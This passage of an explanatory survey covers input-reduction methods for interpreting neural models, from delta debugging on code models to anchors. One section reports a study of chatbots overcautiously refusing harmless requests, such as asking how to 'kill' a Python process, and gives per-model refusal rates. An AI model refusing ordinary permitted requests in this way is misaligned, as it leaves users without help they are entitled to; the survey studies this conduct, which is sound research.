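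The true shares may be higher, because a 1-minimal function can contain the bug even when a smaller passing version does not. Some functions also couldn't be reduced at all, and these count in the detector's favor because they still contain their bugs. For one network, 14% of the flagged Juliet functions couldn't be reduced, mostly because they relied on Windows files and the tests ran on Linux.

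If the bug is missing from the reduced function, the detector didn't need it to call that function vulnerable. The detector may still have used the bug in the full function, where the bug and the surrounding code might each have been enough. Suneja and colleagues have some further evidence that the surrounding code mattered. On the two artificial collections, the bug survived in over 90% of the same functions for all three networks, despite their very different designs. The researchers suspect that all three networks had learned the same quirks of the data.

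In their next paper, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) tried to correct the problem by reducing the training functions too. They labeled each compilable version according to whether it still contained the original bug, and added these versions to the training data. This improved their measure of whether detectors use the real bug by a factor of up to 4.8. Training the networks on simple functions before complex ones improved it by up to 32%.

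### How little code a prediction needs

At about the same time, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) applied ddmin to two tasks with no bug location to check against. Two networks, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predicted the name of a Java method from its code. Two others searched Python functions for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable.

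One of the Java methods sets up a screen in an Android app, and Code2Vec correctly named it `onCreate`. The code contains several clues, including a call to `setContentView`, which Android programmers would recognize. Reducing it character by character left this:

`d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`

The deletions removed the Android clues and left a call to another method named `onCreate`. Along the way, the network's confidence dropped from 1.0 to 0.46, rose to 0.86 after further deletions, and ended at 0.79, so some of the deleted characters had been lowering it.

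On average, ddmin removed 61–62% of the removable tokens in the method-name task and 89–94% in the variable task, where it had to keep every occurrence of a variable. It took about 350 tests per Java method (76 tokens on average) and 240 per Python function (82 tokens). It shortened programs about as much when the network's prediction was wrong as when it was correct, so a short fragment doesn't indicate a correct prediction.

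The size of a minimal input depends on the rules of the test as well as on the network. Code2Vec and Code2Seq accept only code that follows Java's grammar. For Code2Vec, delta debugging produced 351 shortened candidates per method. Only 37 followed the grammar, and 34 of those kept the predicted name, so 314 candidates failed because of the grammar and only 3 because the prediction changed.

In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) replaced ddmin with Perses, a reducer that uses the programming language's grammar. Perses removed 20% more tokens on average and took about half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, it took 8 minutes instead of 17.

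The choice of reducer also changed the apparent explanation. Code2Seq named one method `main`. Deleting characters left the word `Main` in the method's body, deleting tokens left the parameter `args`, and Perses left the method's opening line. Each fragment alone is sufficient for the model to predict `main`, so someone who ran only one reducer would probably have taken its fragment for the reason.

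Rabin and colleagues also compared the reduced versions of different methods with the same name, looking for tokens that appeared in at least half of them. For `main`, these included `String` and `args`. For `get`, Code2Seq's reduced methods had no such token, so a conclusion about `get` drawn from one of them would not have applied to the rest.

They then renamed variables to see whether the predictions changed. In the fragments Perses produced, renaming a variable changed 47% of Code2Vec's predictions and 65% of Code2Seq's. In the full methods, renaming variables from the list of common tokens changed only 18% and 38%. So the full method usually contained enough other evidence to support the prediction without the variable's original name.

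### Sufficient but not necessary

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, consider this a basic flaw in looking for sufficient fragments alone. Their main example is a Java method that adds an item to a list. A network called seq-GNN correctly names it `addItem`, and gives the same answer when shown only this line:

`log("Add item;");`

But deleting the line from the full method barely changes the network's probabilities. This real network shows the same pattern as the invented "Manhattan" example. Wang and colleagues report that deleting the fragments found by the 2021 ddmin technique almost never changed a prediction.

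They therefore require that the network make the same prediction from the fragment alone, that it make a different prediction when the fragment is deleted from the full program, and that no shorter fragment meet both conditions. For the list method, the fragment is `mItems.add()`, the call that does the adding. When this call is deleted, the network names the method `retQueue`.

That last result also shows that the test isn't monotone. The `log` line alone is enough for the network to predict `addItem`, but when the rest of the method is included, the network predicts `retQueue`.

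Wang and colleagues argue that ddmin is unsuitable for code models because it needs monotonicity. On the same method, ddmin stopped at five tokens, `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`, because deleting any one of them changed the prediction. `mItems` and `add` alone would have been enough to preserve it. The "never not funny" example is non-monotonic in the same way, but this time ddmin didn't happen to test the smaller set.

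The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The five tokens are 1-minimal, as ddmin guarantees even without monotonicity. But seq-GNN is not the only code model that breaks monotonicity. Suneja and colleagues show a vulnerability detector that correctly flags a four-line program but fails to flag it when `a = 43;` is added after the faulty line, too late to prevent the fault.

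WheaCha instead starts with the smallest candidates. It tests every single statement, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds a group that is both sufficient and necessary. It then deletes pieces of those statements or replaces names with a word the network has never seen. Replacing a name helps separate its effect from the effect of having any name in that position. Testing every group would be impractical if the answer contained many statements, but in over a million programs, the search never had to go beyond three.

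The final fragments averaged 6–10 tokens, compared with 10–17 for ddmin. The two methods agreed on less than 9% of programs, and ddmin's fragment was never smaller. For 79,208 programs, Wang and colleagues also tried every shorter sequence of tokens, which took almost three months, and found no smaller fragment that qualified. They chose programs that were short or had short fragments, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

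They also tested whether the fragments were an artifact of giving the networks such strange inputs. They generated reduced programs, asked students and professional developers whether each label still fitted, and retrained the networks with these programs included. WheaCha then found exactly the same fragment as before in 92–97% of cases. The 2021 ddmin method did so in 38–46%, and in 21–35% its new fragment was entirely different. The comparison probably favors WheaCha, because the added programs came from its own reduction steps. Even so, a fragment that changes after the network is trained on short programs is weak evidence about how the network handles long ones.

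Requiring necessity also causes a problem when an input is redundant. The invented component responds to either "New York" or "Manhattan". In a text with all three words, {Manhattan} and {New, York} are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other. The smallest sets that meet both conditions are {Manhattan, New} and {Manhattan, York}. Each combines one complete trigger with half of the other, so neither describes what the component responds to.

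### Harmless questions that chatbots refuse

The networks in these studies each did one job. More recently, researchers have applied delta debugging to general-purpose chatbots, which sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to find which words trigger these refusals in six language models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

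They define a minimal refusal-triggering fragment as a 1-minimal part of the prompt that the model refuses when given it alone. Their program deletes whole sentences first, and deletes words only once a single sentence is left. A small language model judges whether each reply is a refusal, and it disagreed with human judgments on six of the 400 replies checked. Finding a fragment took 11 to 18 queries on average, depending on the set of prompts.

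The simplest example is the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which asks how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. The model refuses, and the reduction leaves only the word "kill". When "terminate" replaces "kill" in the full question, the model answers it.

The reduction shows that the word is enough alone, and the substitution shows that it also makes a difference in the original question. Together, these results are close to what WheaCha requires. But on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, rewording the fragment ended only 40–62% of refusals, depending on the model. In the other cases, another part of the prompt may also have been enough, or the model may have refused because of the meaning, which the rewording was supposed to preserve. Rewriting the whole prompt ended 50–73% of refusals, so some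 did not depend on particular words. On a second collection, XSTest, where prompts average eight words and leave less room for another trigger, rewording the fragment ended 72–100%.

Zhou and colleagues also put the fragments into new prompts. They wanted more examples of mistaken refusals, but the results also test whether a minimal trigger generalizes. They asked a language model to write harmless requests that looked sensitive and contained the words of one or more fragments. One request combined "create misleading" with "convincing hoaxes" and asked for help with a magic show. Two other models then scored the requests, and Zhou and colleagues discarded any that seemed too harmful or too innocent.

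The comparison of different numbers of fragments used one model, Qwen3-30B. It refused 29.6% of the new prompts built from one fragment, 37.9% of those built from two, and 31.1% of those built from three. Every fragment had caused a refusal on its own, so a single fragment's effect did not carry over to a new context about 70% of the time.

Even 29.6% may overstate the effect of the fragment, because the new prompts were written to look sensitive. The closest thing to a control is a set of harmless prompts that the researchers made by rewriting the original ones without using fragments, and Qwen3-30B refused 17.3% of those. The fragments probably do raise the chance of refusal, but the two sets differ in other ways, so the gap of 12 percentage points is only a rough estimate of their effect. The new prompts also didn't have to keep a fragment's words together or in order, which may have weakened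 some triggers.

The other five models were tested only with pairs of fragments. The table compares those results with the results for the original OR-Bench prompts. It also shows the share of refusals that ended when only the fragment was reworded.

| Model | Original prompts refused | New prompts with two fragments refused | Refusals ended by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 76.6% | 40.1% |
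| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 73.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.4% | 56.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.1% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 38.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 37.9% | 60.6% |

Results differ more between models than between old and new prompts. A model's general tendency to refuse therefore predicts the outcome better than the presence of the fragments does. Rewording also tends to help less with models that refuse more, perhaps because more parts of each prompt can trigger a refusal on their own.

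A fragment can fail to generalize even when the reduction is sound. A chatbot that takes context into account should treat "kill" differently when the next words are "a python process". Its refusals should therefore not be monotone, because adding harmless context should turn a refusal into an answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such interactions can make a fragment trigger refusal for a different reason from the full prompt, so they call it a minimal sufficient trigger and not the unique root cause. For example, the word "kill" sent alone may well trigger refusal for reasons unrelated to Python.

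### When the same prompt gets different answers

Chatbots normally choose each word of a reply partly at random, so they may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The test p(S) then has no fixed value, so ddmin's guarantee no longer holds.

The errors also tend to favor keeping useless fragments. Suppose a model refuses each of 18 useless fragments 20% of the time. If the program tests each one once, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98%. The program will then keep a refused fragment, discard the rest of the prompt, and continue from text that the model usually answers. Requiring three refusals out of three lowers the chance to about 13%, but triples the number of queries for fragments that keep being refused.

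Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero during the reduction, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. This makes the test far more repeatable, but the result describes only the model's reply at that setting, and a user with ordinary settings may get a different one.

Zero temperature doesn't remove the problem entirely. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, reduced a few-shot prompt, whose worked examples showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They ran each test twice, and a shortened prompt passed only if the model produced the same formulas as with the full prompt on two new pairs of requests both times. If the second run differed from the first, they marked the test unresolved, as ddmin allows.

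This removed an average of 65% of the example's characters across six models at two temperatures, ranging from 38% to 87%. Alfageeh and colleagues then ran each final prompt ten more times. At zero temperature, four of the six models matched the original formulas every time. Mistral-Small-24B, one of the other two, left out a required formula in nine of the ten runs, even though its prompt had passed the test twice.

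The shortened prompts were also partly specific to the model that produced them. Alfageeh and colleagues tried each prompt on the other five models at zero temperature, for a total of 30 combinations. The output was usable in 22 of them, and in eight it matched the original formulas every time. The prompt reduced on Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other models.

These results measure repeatability but give little evidence about monotonicity, because the experiment didn't put deleted text back to see whether a passing prompt would then fail. This would be easy to check for refusals. A researcher could start with the reduced prompt "kill", add back the discarded words a few at a time, run each query several times, and record when the model starts to answer.

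## Classifiers that keep their answer when the input stops making sense

The word "kill" might plausibly make a chatbot refuse, but other reductions end with something that has no visible connection to the answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a network a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, who took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV for a lighting system and spent it on his "Colorado Springs experiments". The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the network picked out the right phrase with a confidence of 0.78. They then removed words from the question for as long as the answer stayed the same. Only "did" was left, and the network's confidence had risen to 0.91.

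### Removing the least important word

They call the method input reduction. It needs a network that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Let y be the network's answer to the full input x, and f(y | x) the probability of that answer. The importance of word i is the drop in this probability that results from deleting the word:

g(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without i)

The algorithm repeats three steps.

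1. Calculate the importance of every remaining word.
2. Delete the least important word.
3. If the network still answers y, return to step 1. Otherwise put the word back and stop.

Calculating g exactly takes one run of the network per word. Feng and colleagues instead estimated it for all words at once from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. They report that the estimate selects the same words for deletion as the exact calculation.

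With two possible labels and exact importances, the result is 1-minimal, because if the deletion that lowers y's probability least changes the answer, every other deletion does too. With three labels, it may not be. Deleting one word could leave y at 0.40 and another label at 0.45, while deleting a different word leaves y at 0.36 and the other two labels at 0.32 each. The algorithm tries the first deletion because it leaves y higher, and stops when the answer changes, even though the second deletion would have kept the answer the same.

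Feng and colleagues added a beam search to find shorter reduced inputs. It keeps several partly reduced versions of the text at once and tries deleting any of the five least important words from each. It tries fewer deletions as the text gets shorter.

Feng and colleagues tested three tasks, each with its own network. In SQuAD, the network answers a question about a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. If every reduced SNLI sentence kept at least one word, then at least half were a single word. The networks' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

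People did much worse with the reduced texts. For 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly, one group of crowd workers saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. Scores were lower with the reduced versions, at 32% instead of 81% on SQuAD and 41% instead of 76% on VQA. On SNLI, the score dropped from 76% to 28% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 76% to 61% for contradictions and from 55% to 53% for neutral pairs. People who can't tell how two sentences are related probably seldom answer that one follows from the other, which would explain this pattern.

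A network may also have a default answer. On SQuAD, only the question was shortened, and the Tesla paragraph contains few phrases that could answer any question. If the network would also pick "Colorado Springs experiments" for an empty question, the surviving "did" is no evidence about how it processes questions. The empty-input check can test this by keeping the paragraph and removing the whole question.

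A second SQuAD example is harder to dismiss. According to its paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The network answered "Stanford University" at every step below. The two confidences are for the answer's start and end positions.

| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
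| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The first word removed is "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team. The network may simply be matching "practice" in the question with "practiced at" in the paragraph. This first deletion is better evidence than the last one because it removes only one word and leaves the question close to normal English.

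The order of deletion also depends on interactions between words. In a question about which company won a free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step. Once "QuickBooks" was deleted, "advertisement" became the least important word and was deleted next. A ranking of the words in the full question would not have predicted this.

### Does a scrap reveal anything about the full question?

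The network is trained only on complete questions, so nothing in training discourages it from giving a confident answer when the question is just "did". Its answer to "did" may therefore have little to do with how it answers the full question.

Feng and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute their results to overconfidence on inputs that plainly belong to no class, which other researchers call rubbish examples. Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because SQuAD networks saved earlier in training gave similar reductions.

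They tried to fix the problem by training the networks to be unsure about reduced inputs. They reduced every training example, then trained the networks further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples x. The second, weighted by λ, rewards high entropy H on reduced examples x̃. Entropy is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all answers.

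Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than one percentage point. The reduced texts grew to an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People's scores on the reduced texts rose from 32% to 52% on SQuAD and from 41% to 52% on VQA. On SNLI, they rose by three to five points for two labels and fell by two points for neutral pairs. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not lengthen the reduced texts.

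This partial success supports the objection. The network answered full questions about equally well before and after the extra training, yet the same question reduced to "did" before the training and to a readable phrase after it. The training may have changed how the network processes full questions, but it targeted question fragments, so most of the change was probably in how the network handles those. Similarly, many of the fragments ddmin found for Wang, Wang and Wang's code networks changed after the networks had trained on short programs.

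Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a network with a different design, and it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3% of the time. This suggests that the predictions are not pure accident, since with three labels, unrelated predictions would match far less often. Both networks had probably learned the same patterns from the data. SNLI is known to contain such patterns. For example, a classifier can often guess the label from the second sentence without seeing the first.

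### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues published a related method in the same year. It looks for a sufficient input subset, a small set of features that keeps the network's score f at or above a threshold τ when neutral values replace all the others. They used each feature's average over the data as its neutral value. Sampled values affected predictions about as much as averages did, while zeros affected them more. If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the method returns nothing.

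It works as follows.

1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and run the network. Permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, last masked first, until the score reaches τ. The restored features are one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input. If the remaining features still reach τ, go back to step 1 with only those features. Otherwise stop.

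Input reduction stops when the score would fall below τ, but backward selection in step 1 continues because the score may recover. For example, masking any one word of "never not funny" brings the score of the praise component from earlier below τ. Backward selection keeps masking words and can end with "funny" alone, if it doesn't mask that word first.

Each subset is 1-minimal. Suppose step 2 stops with a set S. Before step 2 added the last feature, the score was below τ. That feature is the one whose removal from S lowers the score least, so removing any other single feature would also leave the score below τ. S may still not be subset-minimal.

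Step 3 makes the method useful for redundant inputs. In the example of the invented component that responds to "New York" and to "Manhattan", suppose the input contains all three words and τ is 2. Masking "Manhattan" leaves a score of 4, while masking either of the other words leaves 3, so "Manhattan" is masked first. Masking "New" or "York" next leaves 0. Restoring these two words gives the first subset, {New, York}. "Manhattan" still scores 3 on its own, so it becomes the second subset. Unlike the earlier searches, this one finds both triggers separately and in full.

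Each subset is sufficient alone. Masking all the subsets together always brings the score below τ, unless they cover the whole input, so the collection is necessary as a whole. The collection still misses overlapping triggers, such as Rodler's two contradictions.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict how highly a beer reviewer rates the aroma. One review contained three separate subsets of words, each enough on its own for a positive prediction. They also grouped the subsets from many reviews. For one network, some groups contained general praise such as "amazing" and "wonderful", others contained fruits such as grapefruit and mango, and others mentioned crème brûlée. Subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for another of similar accuracy, so the subsets describe a particular network rather than what makes a review positive.

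Sometimes the subsets match an independently known pattern. Carter and colleagues reduced DNA sequences for 422 networks, each predicting whether a particular protein binds to a sequence. Biologists have catalogued the short patterns these proteins recognize, and the subsets were closer to those patterns than the fragments found by other methods were. The catalog describes the proteins, not the networks, but a network that predicts binding accurately has probably learned something similar. This task is unusually favorable for the method because a short stretch of DNA determines much of the answer.

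### A few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, starting with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. With τ at 0.99, the subsets for three networks averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

ImageNet has larger images and 1,000 classes. Finding one subset of an 89,401-pixel image with the original procedure would take about 4 billion runs of the network, so Carter and colleagues masked 100 pixels at a time in an order set by the gradient. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. With τ at 0.9, they averaged 9.1% of the image for the Inception v3 network. In a photo of a pizza, the remaining pixels mainly showed the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda they included bamboo,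 and in one of a traffic light they showed sky.

The position of the pixels is weaker evidence than it looks. For one CIFAR-10 network, they clustered along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When it broke ties at random, the pixels moved toward the center. The faster gradient method, also on CIFAR-10, selected pixels near the edges. On ImageNet, where Carter and colleagues used only the faster method, the pixels again clustered near the borders. They take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. It may, but the algorithm could have produced some of the clustering.

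To compare the networks with people more directly, Carter and colleagues used the same backward selection to keep exactly 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. The networks' accuracy on these images was within half a percentage point of their accuracy on full images, and their average confidence was slightly higher. Four people classified 100 of the reduced images and got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people on full images. They got 40% right with 30% of the pixels and 68% right with half of them. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

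### Training new networks on the remaining pixels

The objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too, since ordinary training never shows a network an image that is 95% blank. To address it, Carter and colleagues cut every training image down to its selected pixels, trained new networks on these images alone, and tested them on held-out images cut down in the same way. Sparse images are the normal input for these new networks. If the selected pixels contained no information about the class, the networks would do no better than guessing.

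The table gives each network's accuracy on held-out images of the same kind it was trained on. The sparse images keep 5% of the pixels for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet.

| Data and network | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
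| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

This settles one part of the dispute by showing that the original networks' answers to sparse images are not arbitrary. They follow regularities that other networks can learn and that hold for new images. The random pixels are the clearest evidence that sparse images contain information about the class, because no network selected them, yet they gave about five times the accuracy of guessing on CIFAR-10 and far more than five times on ImageNet.

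The selected pixels are harder to interpret because a trained network chose them, in both the training and test images, to support its own prediction, so the choice itself can reveal that prediction. For example, a program could keep the top left corner of every image it classifies as a cat and the bottom right corner of every image it classifies as a dog. A new network could learn which corner goes with which class and match the program's accuracy, even if both corners always showed plain wall. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the predicted class rather than the true one, so the correct answer couldn't leak into the images, but the original network's answer could.

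Carter and colleagues' results suggest that the selection of pixels passes on some of the selecting network's answers. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy when it trains on full images. When it trained on only the 5% of pixels that the more accurate ResNet18 had selected, it reached 94.9%, close to ResNet18's own score. In all six combinations of networks that they tried, the new network's accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels. They conclude from these results that the pixels hold valid signals regardless of the network's design.

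But a second ResNet18, trained the same way on full images, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's sparse images. The paper's explanation is that the data contain many patterns that would each suffice, and every network learns its own. That could be true alongside the leak, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Selection made less difference on ImageNet, where Inception v3 scored seven points higher with selected pixels than with random ones. When the model was allowed five guesses per image, it scored slightly higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

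The experiment also doesn't show what the original networks use when they see a whole photograph. The networks trained on selected CIFAR-10 pixels classified only 21% to 42% of full images correctly, so what they learned from those pixels was of limited use on full images. Masking the selected pixels in the full image would test the original network more directly, although redundancy could hide an effect.

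Training networks on images with missing pixels can reduce the problem. Carter and colleagues blanked out a random 20% of the pixels in every image, in both training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew. Accuracy fell by one to three points on normal images but rose by five to six on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. This only partly answers the objection, because blanking out 20% is still far less than blanking out 95%.

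### Minimal images for people and for machines

The four people who classified sparse images were at a disadvantage because the pixels had been selected by and for a network. A dispute over minimal recognizable images shows how much this matters.

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still recognize. The study had thousands of participants, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. They saw an object, then slightly smaller or less sharp versions of it, and the process was repeated with any version that at least half the viewers recognized. A minimal image is one that at least half the viewers recognize, while fewer than half recognize any slightly reduced version of it.

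The share of people who recognized the object fell by an average of 71 percentage points between a minimal image and its reduced version. For computer vision programs shown the same pairs, the drop was only 14 points. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lack.

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested every square crop of a given size to find those that a network classified correctly but got wrong after a tiny change. For 40 such pairs of crops, differing in size by two pixels, the network's confidence differed by 56 points on average, while people's success differed by only 14.5 points. The human drop may be small partly because two pixels is a much smaller change than the 20% steps in the human study. But the networks' fragile crops were also in different places from people's minimal images,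 with less than 6% overlap.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated Ullman's search with a network instead of human viewers. The network's probability for the correct class fell by 99 percentage points from the last crop that passed to the highest-scoring of its reduced versions.

| Who selected the images | Drop for people | Drop for machines |
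|---|---|---|
| People (Ullman and colleagues) | 71 | 14 |
| Networks (Srivastava and colleagues) | 14.5 | 56 |
| A network (Funke and colleagues) | not tested | 99 |

The drop in recognition is large for the viewer, human or network, used to select the minimal images and small for the other. This is because the search stops where that viewer starts to fail, and the other need not fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that machines are less sensitive than people to small details. They note that by the same reasoning, people's steady performance on network-selected crops would show that people lack something essential for recognition.

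The figures are not fully comparable because the human drop is a share of viewers, while the 99 points are a change in one network's confidence, which often jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1. That network also uses only small local patches of the image. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, provide some evidence that the steep drops don't come from unfamiliar inputs. They trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes, so no patch size was new to the network classifying it. In 3,492 of 5,000 images, confidence still fell by more than 50 points between two neighboring sizes.

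The same caution applies to any component of a model. If a researcher cuts tokens from a text until removing any one more would stop a neuron from firing, every remaining token will matter to that neuron. The search method guarantees this result, so it is not independent evidence that the tokens form a meaningful unit.

### Whether current language models do the same

The networks in these studies were small by today's standards and had learned one task each. Large language models can also keep their output when much of the prompt is removed. In the prompt reductions by Alfageeh and colleagues, the two models with about 70 billion parameters kept their output after losing 79% and 86% of the example's characters, compared with 44% and 52% for two smaller models. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite prompts instead of deleting parts of them. The new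 prompts were 4% to 25% as long as the originals and produced similar outputs, but prompts could be shortened more for the smaller of two models, so it is unclear whether larger models need less of their input.

These shortened prompts mostly still made sense, or at least contained the main instruction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words that people need. They used the same task as SNLI, deciding how two sentences relate, and deleted every noun. A sentence such as "Two men are dancing on the street" becomes "Two are dancing on the". They did not search for the smallest passing input, but the test also shows how much a model can do with damaged text. They measured what share of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

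R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On MNLI, a widely used collection similar to SNLI, the seven language models that answer directly kept 36% to 70%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Because this is only one model, tested on 400 items per task, it is too early to say that reasoning removes the difference between MNLI and ANLI.

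The damaged text also pushed some models toward a single answer. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96–99% of the items in three of the collections, including MNLI. If input reduction started from an item with this label, almost any remaining fragment would keep the label, so the fragment would reveal only the model's default answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest-scoring label. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI, the correction raised R from 22% to 49%. Input reduction could use the same correction.

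Models might also do well on damaged MNLI items because they memorized the originals in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI, including its wording cues, such as "not" and "never" in contradictions, and others avoided these cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words like "not", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way. They kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. The models were evidently using the cues, and memorization can't explain these results.

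Yet on complete items without the cues, every model was right 93% to 98% of the time. The models can work out how two sentences relate without a shortcut, though they can often guess the relation from a few leftover words when a shortcut is available. If a complete item allows both methods, a correct answer from its leftover words doesn't show which method the model used on the complete item.

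## Anchor rules checked by formal proof

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) hold a few words of a sentence fixed, replace the others with different words, and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. If it nearly always does, the fixed words are an anchor. The input stays at full length, whereas delta debugging and input reduction remove most of it and test what is left.

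Anchors avoid some of the trouble with default answers. Suppose a film-review classifier labels any text without criticism positive. Deleting words from "This movie is not bad" can then leave only "movie", which is sufficient alone. But "movie" is not an anchor, because many full sentences about a movie are negative. Conversely, an anchor may not be sufficient alone, because it is tested only alongside other words.

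### Precision and coverage

Let x be the input and f(x) the model's prediction. A rule A is a set of conditions that x meets, such as containing "not" and containing "bad". A(z) is 1 if another input z meets all the conditions and 0 if it doesn't. D is the distribution that supplies variations of x, and D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to variations that meet the rule. The precision of A is the share of these variations that get the same prediction as x:

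prec(A) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))], with z drawn from D(z | A)

E stands for the average, and 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95.

Several rules may reach this threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all variations that happen to meet the rule:

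cov(A) = E[A(z)], with z drawn from D

The complete input always has a precision of 1, but it covers almost no other inputs. Adding a condition can never raise coverage, so preferring rules with higher coverage tends to produce short rules.

The distribution D depends on the kind of data. For text, the program replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, and is more likely to pick words with similar meanings. The result usually still reads as English. For a table, the program keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest from another row. For images, it keeps the patches in the rule and lays another picture over the others, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic. Precision is measured under a particular D, so a rule that is an anchor under one distribution may not be one under another.

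For a neural network that rated film reviews, "This movie is not bad" had the anchor {not, bad}. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that D replaces "not" with "very" half the time and "bad" with "good" half the time, and that the classifier handles negation correctly.

| Words held fixed | Variations with a positive label | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | "not bad" and "very good", out of four | 0.5 | 1 |
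| not | "not bad", out of two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bad | "not bad", out of two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | "not bad", out of one | 1 | 0.25 |

Neither word raises the precision without the other, so this is a pure interaction. LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, gives each word a separate weight, so it cannot express the interaction. It gave "not" a positive weight in this sentence, which would mislead anyone who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good".

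### The search and its guarantee

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the program builds them up one condition at a time.

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Add one condition to each current rule, in every possible way. Drop any candidate that doesn't have higher coverage than the best anchor so far.
3. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
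4. If any of them is an anchor and has higher coverage than the best so far, record it.
5. Return to step 2 until no candidates remain, then report the best anchor.

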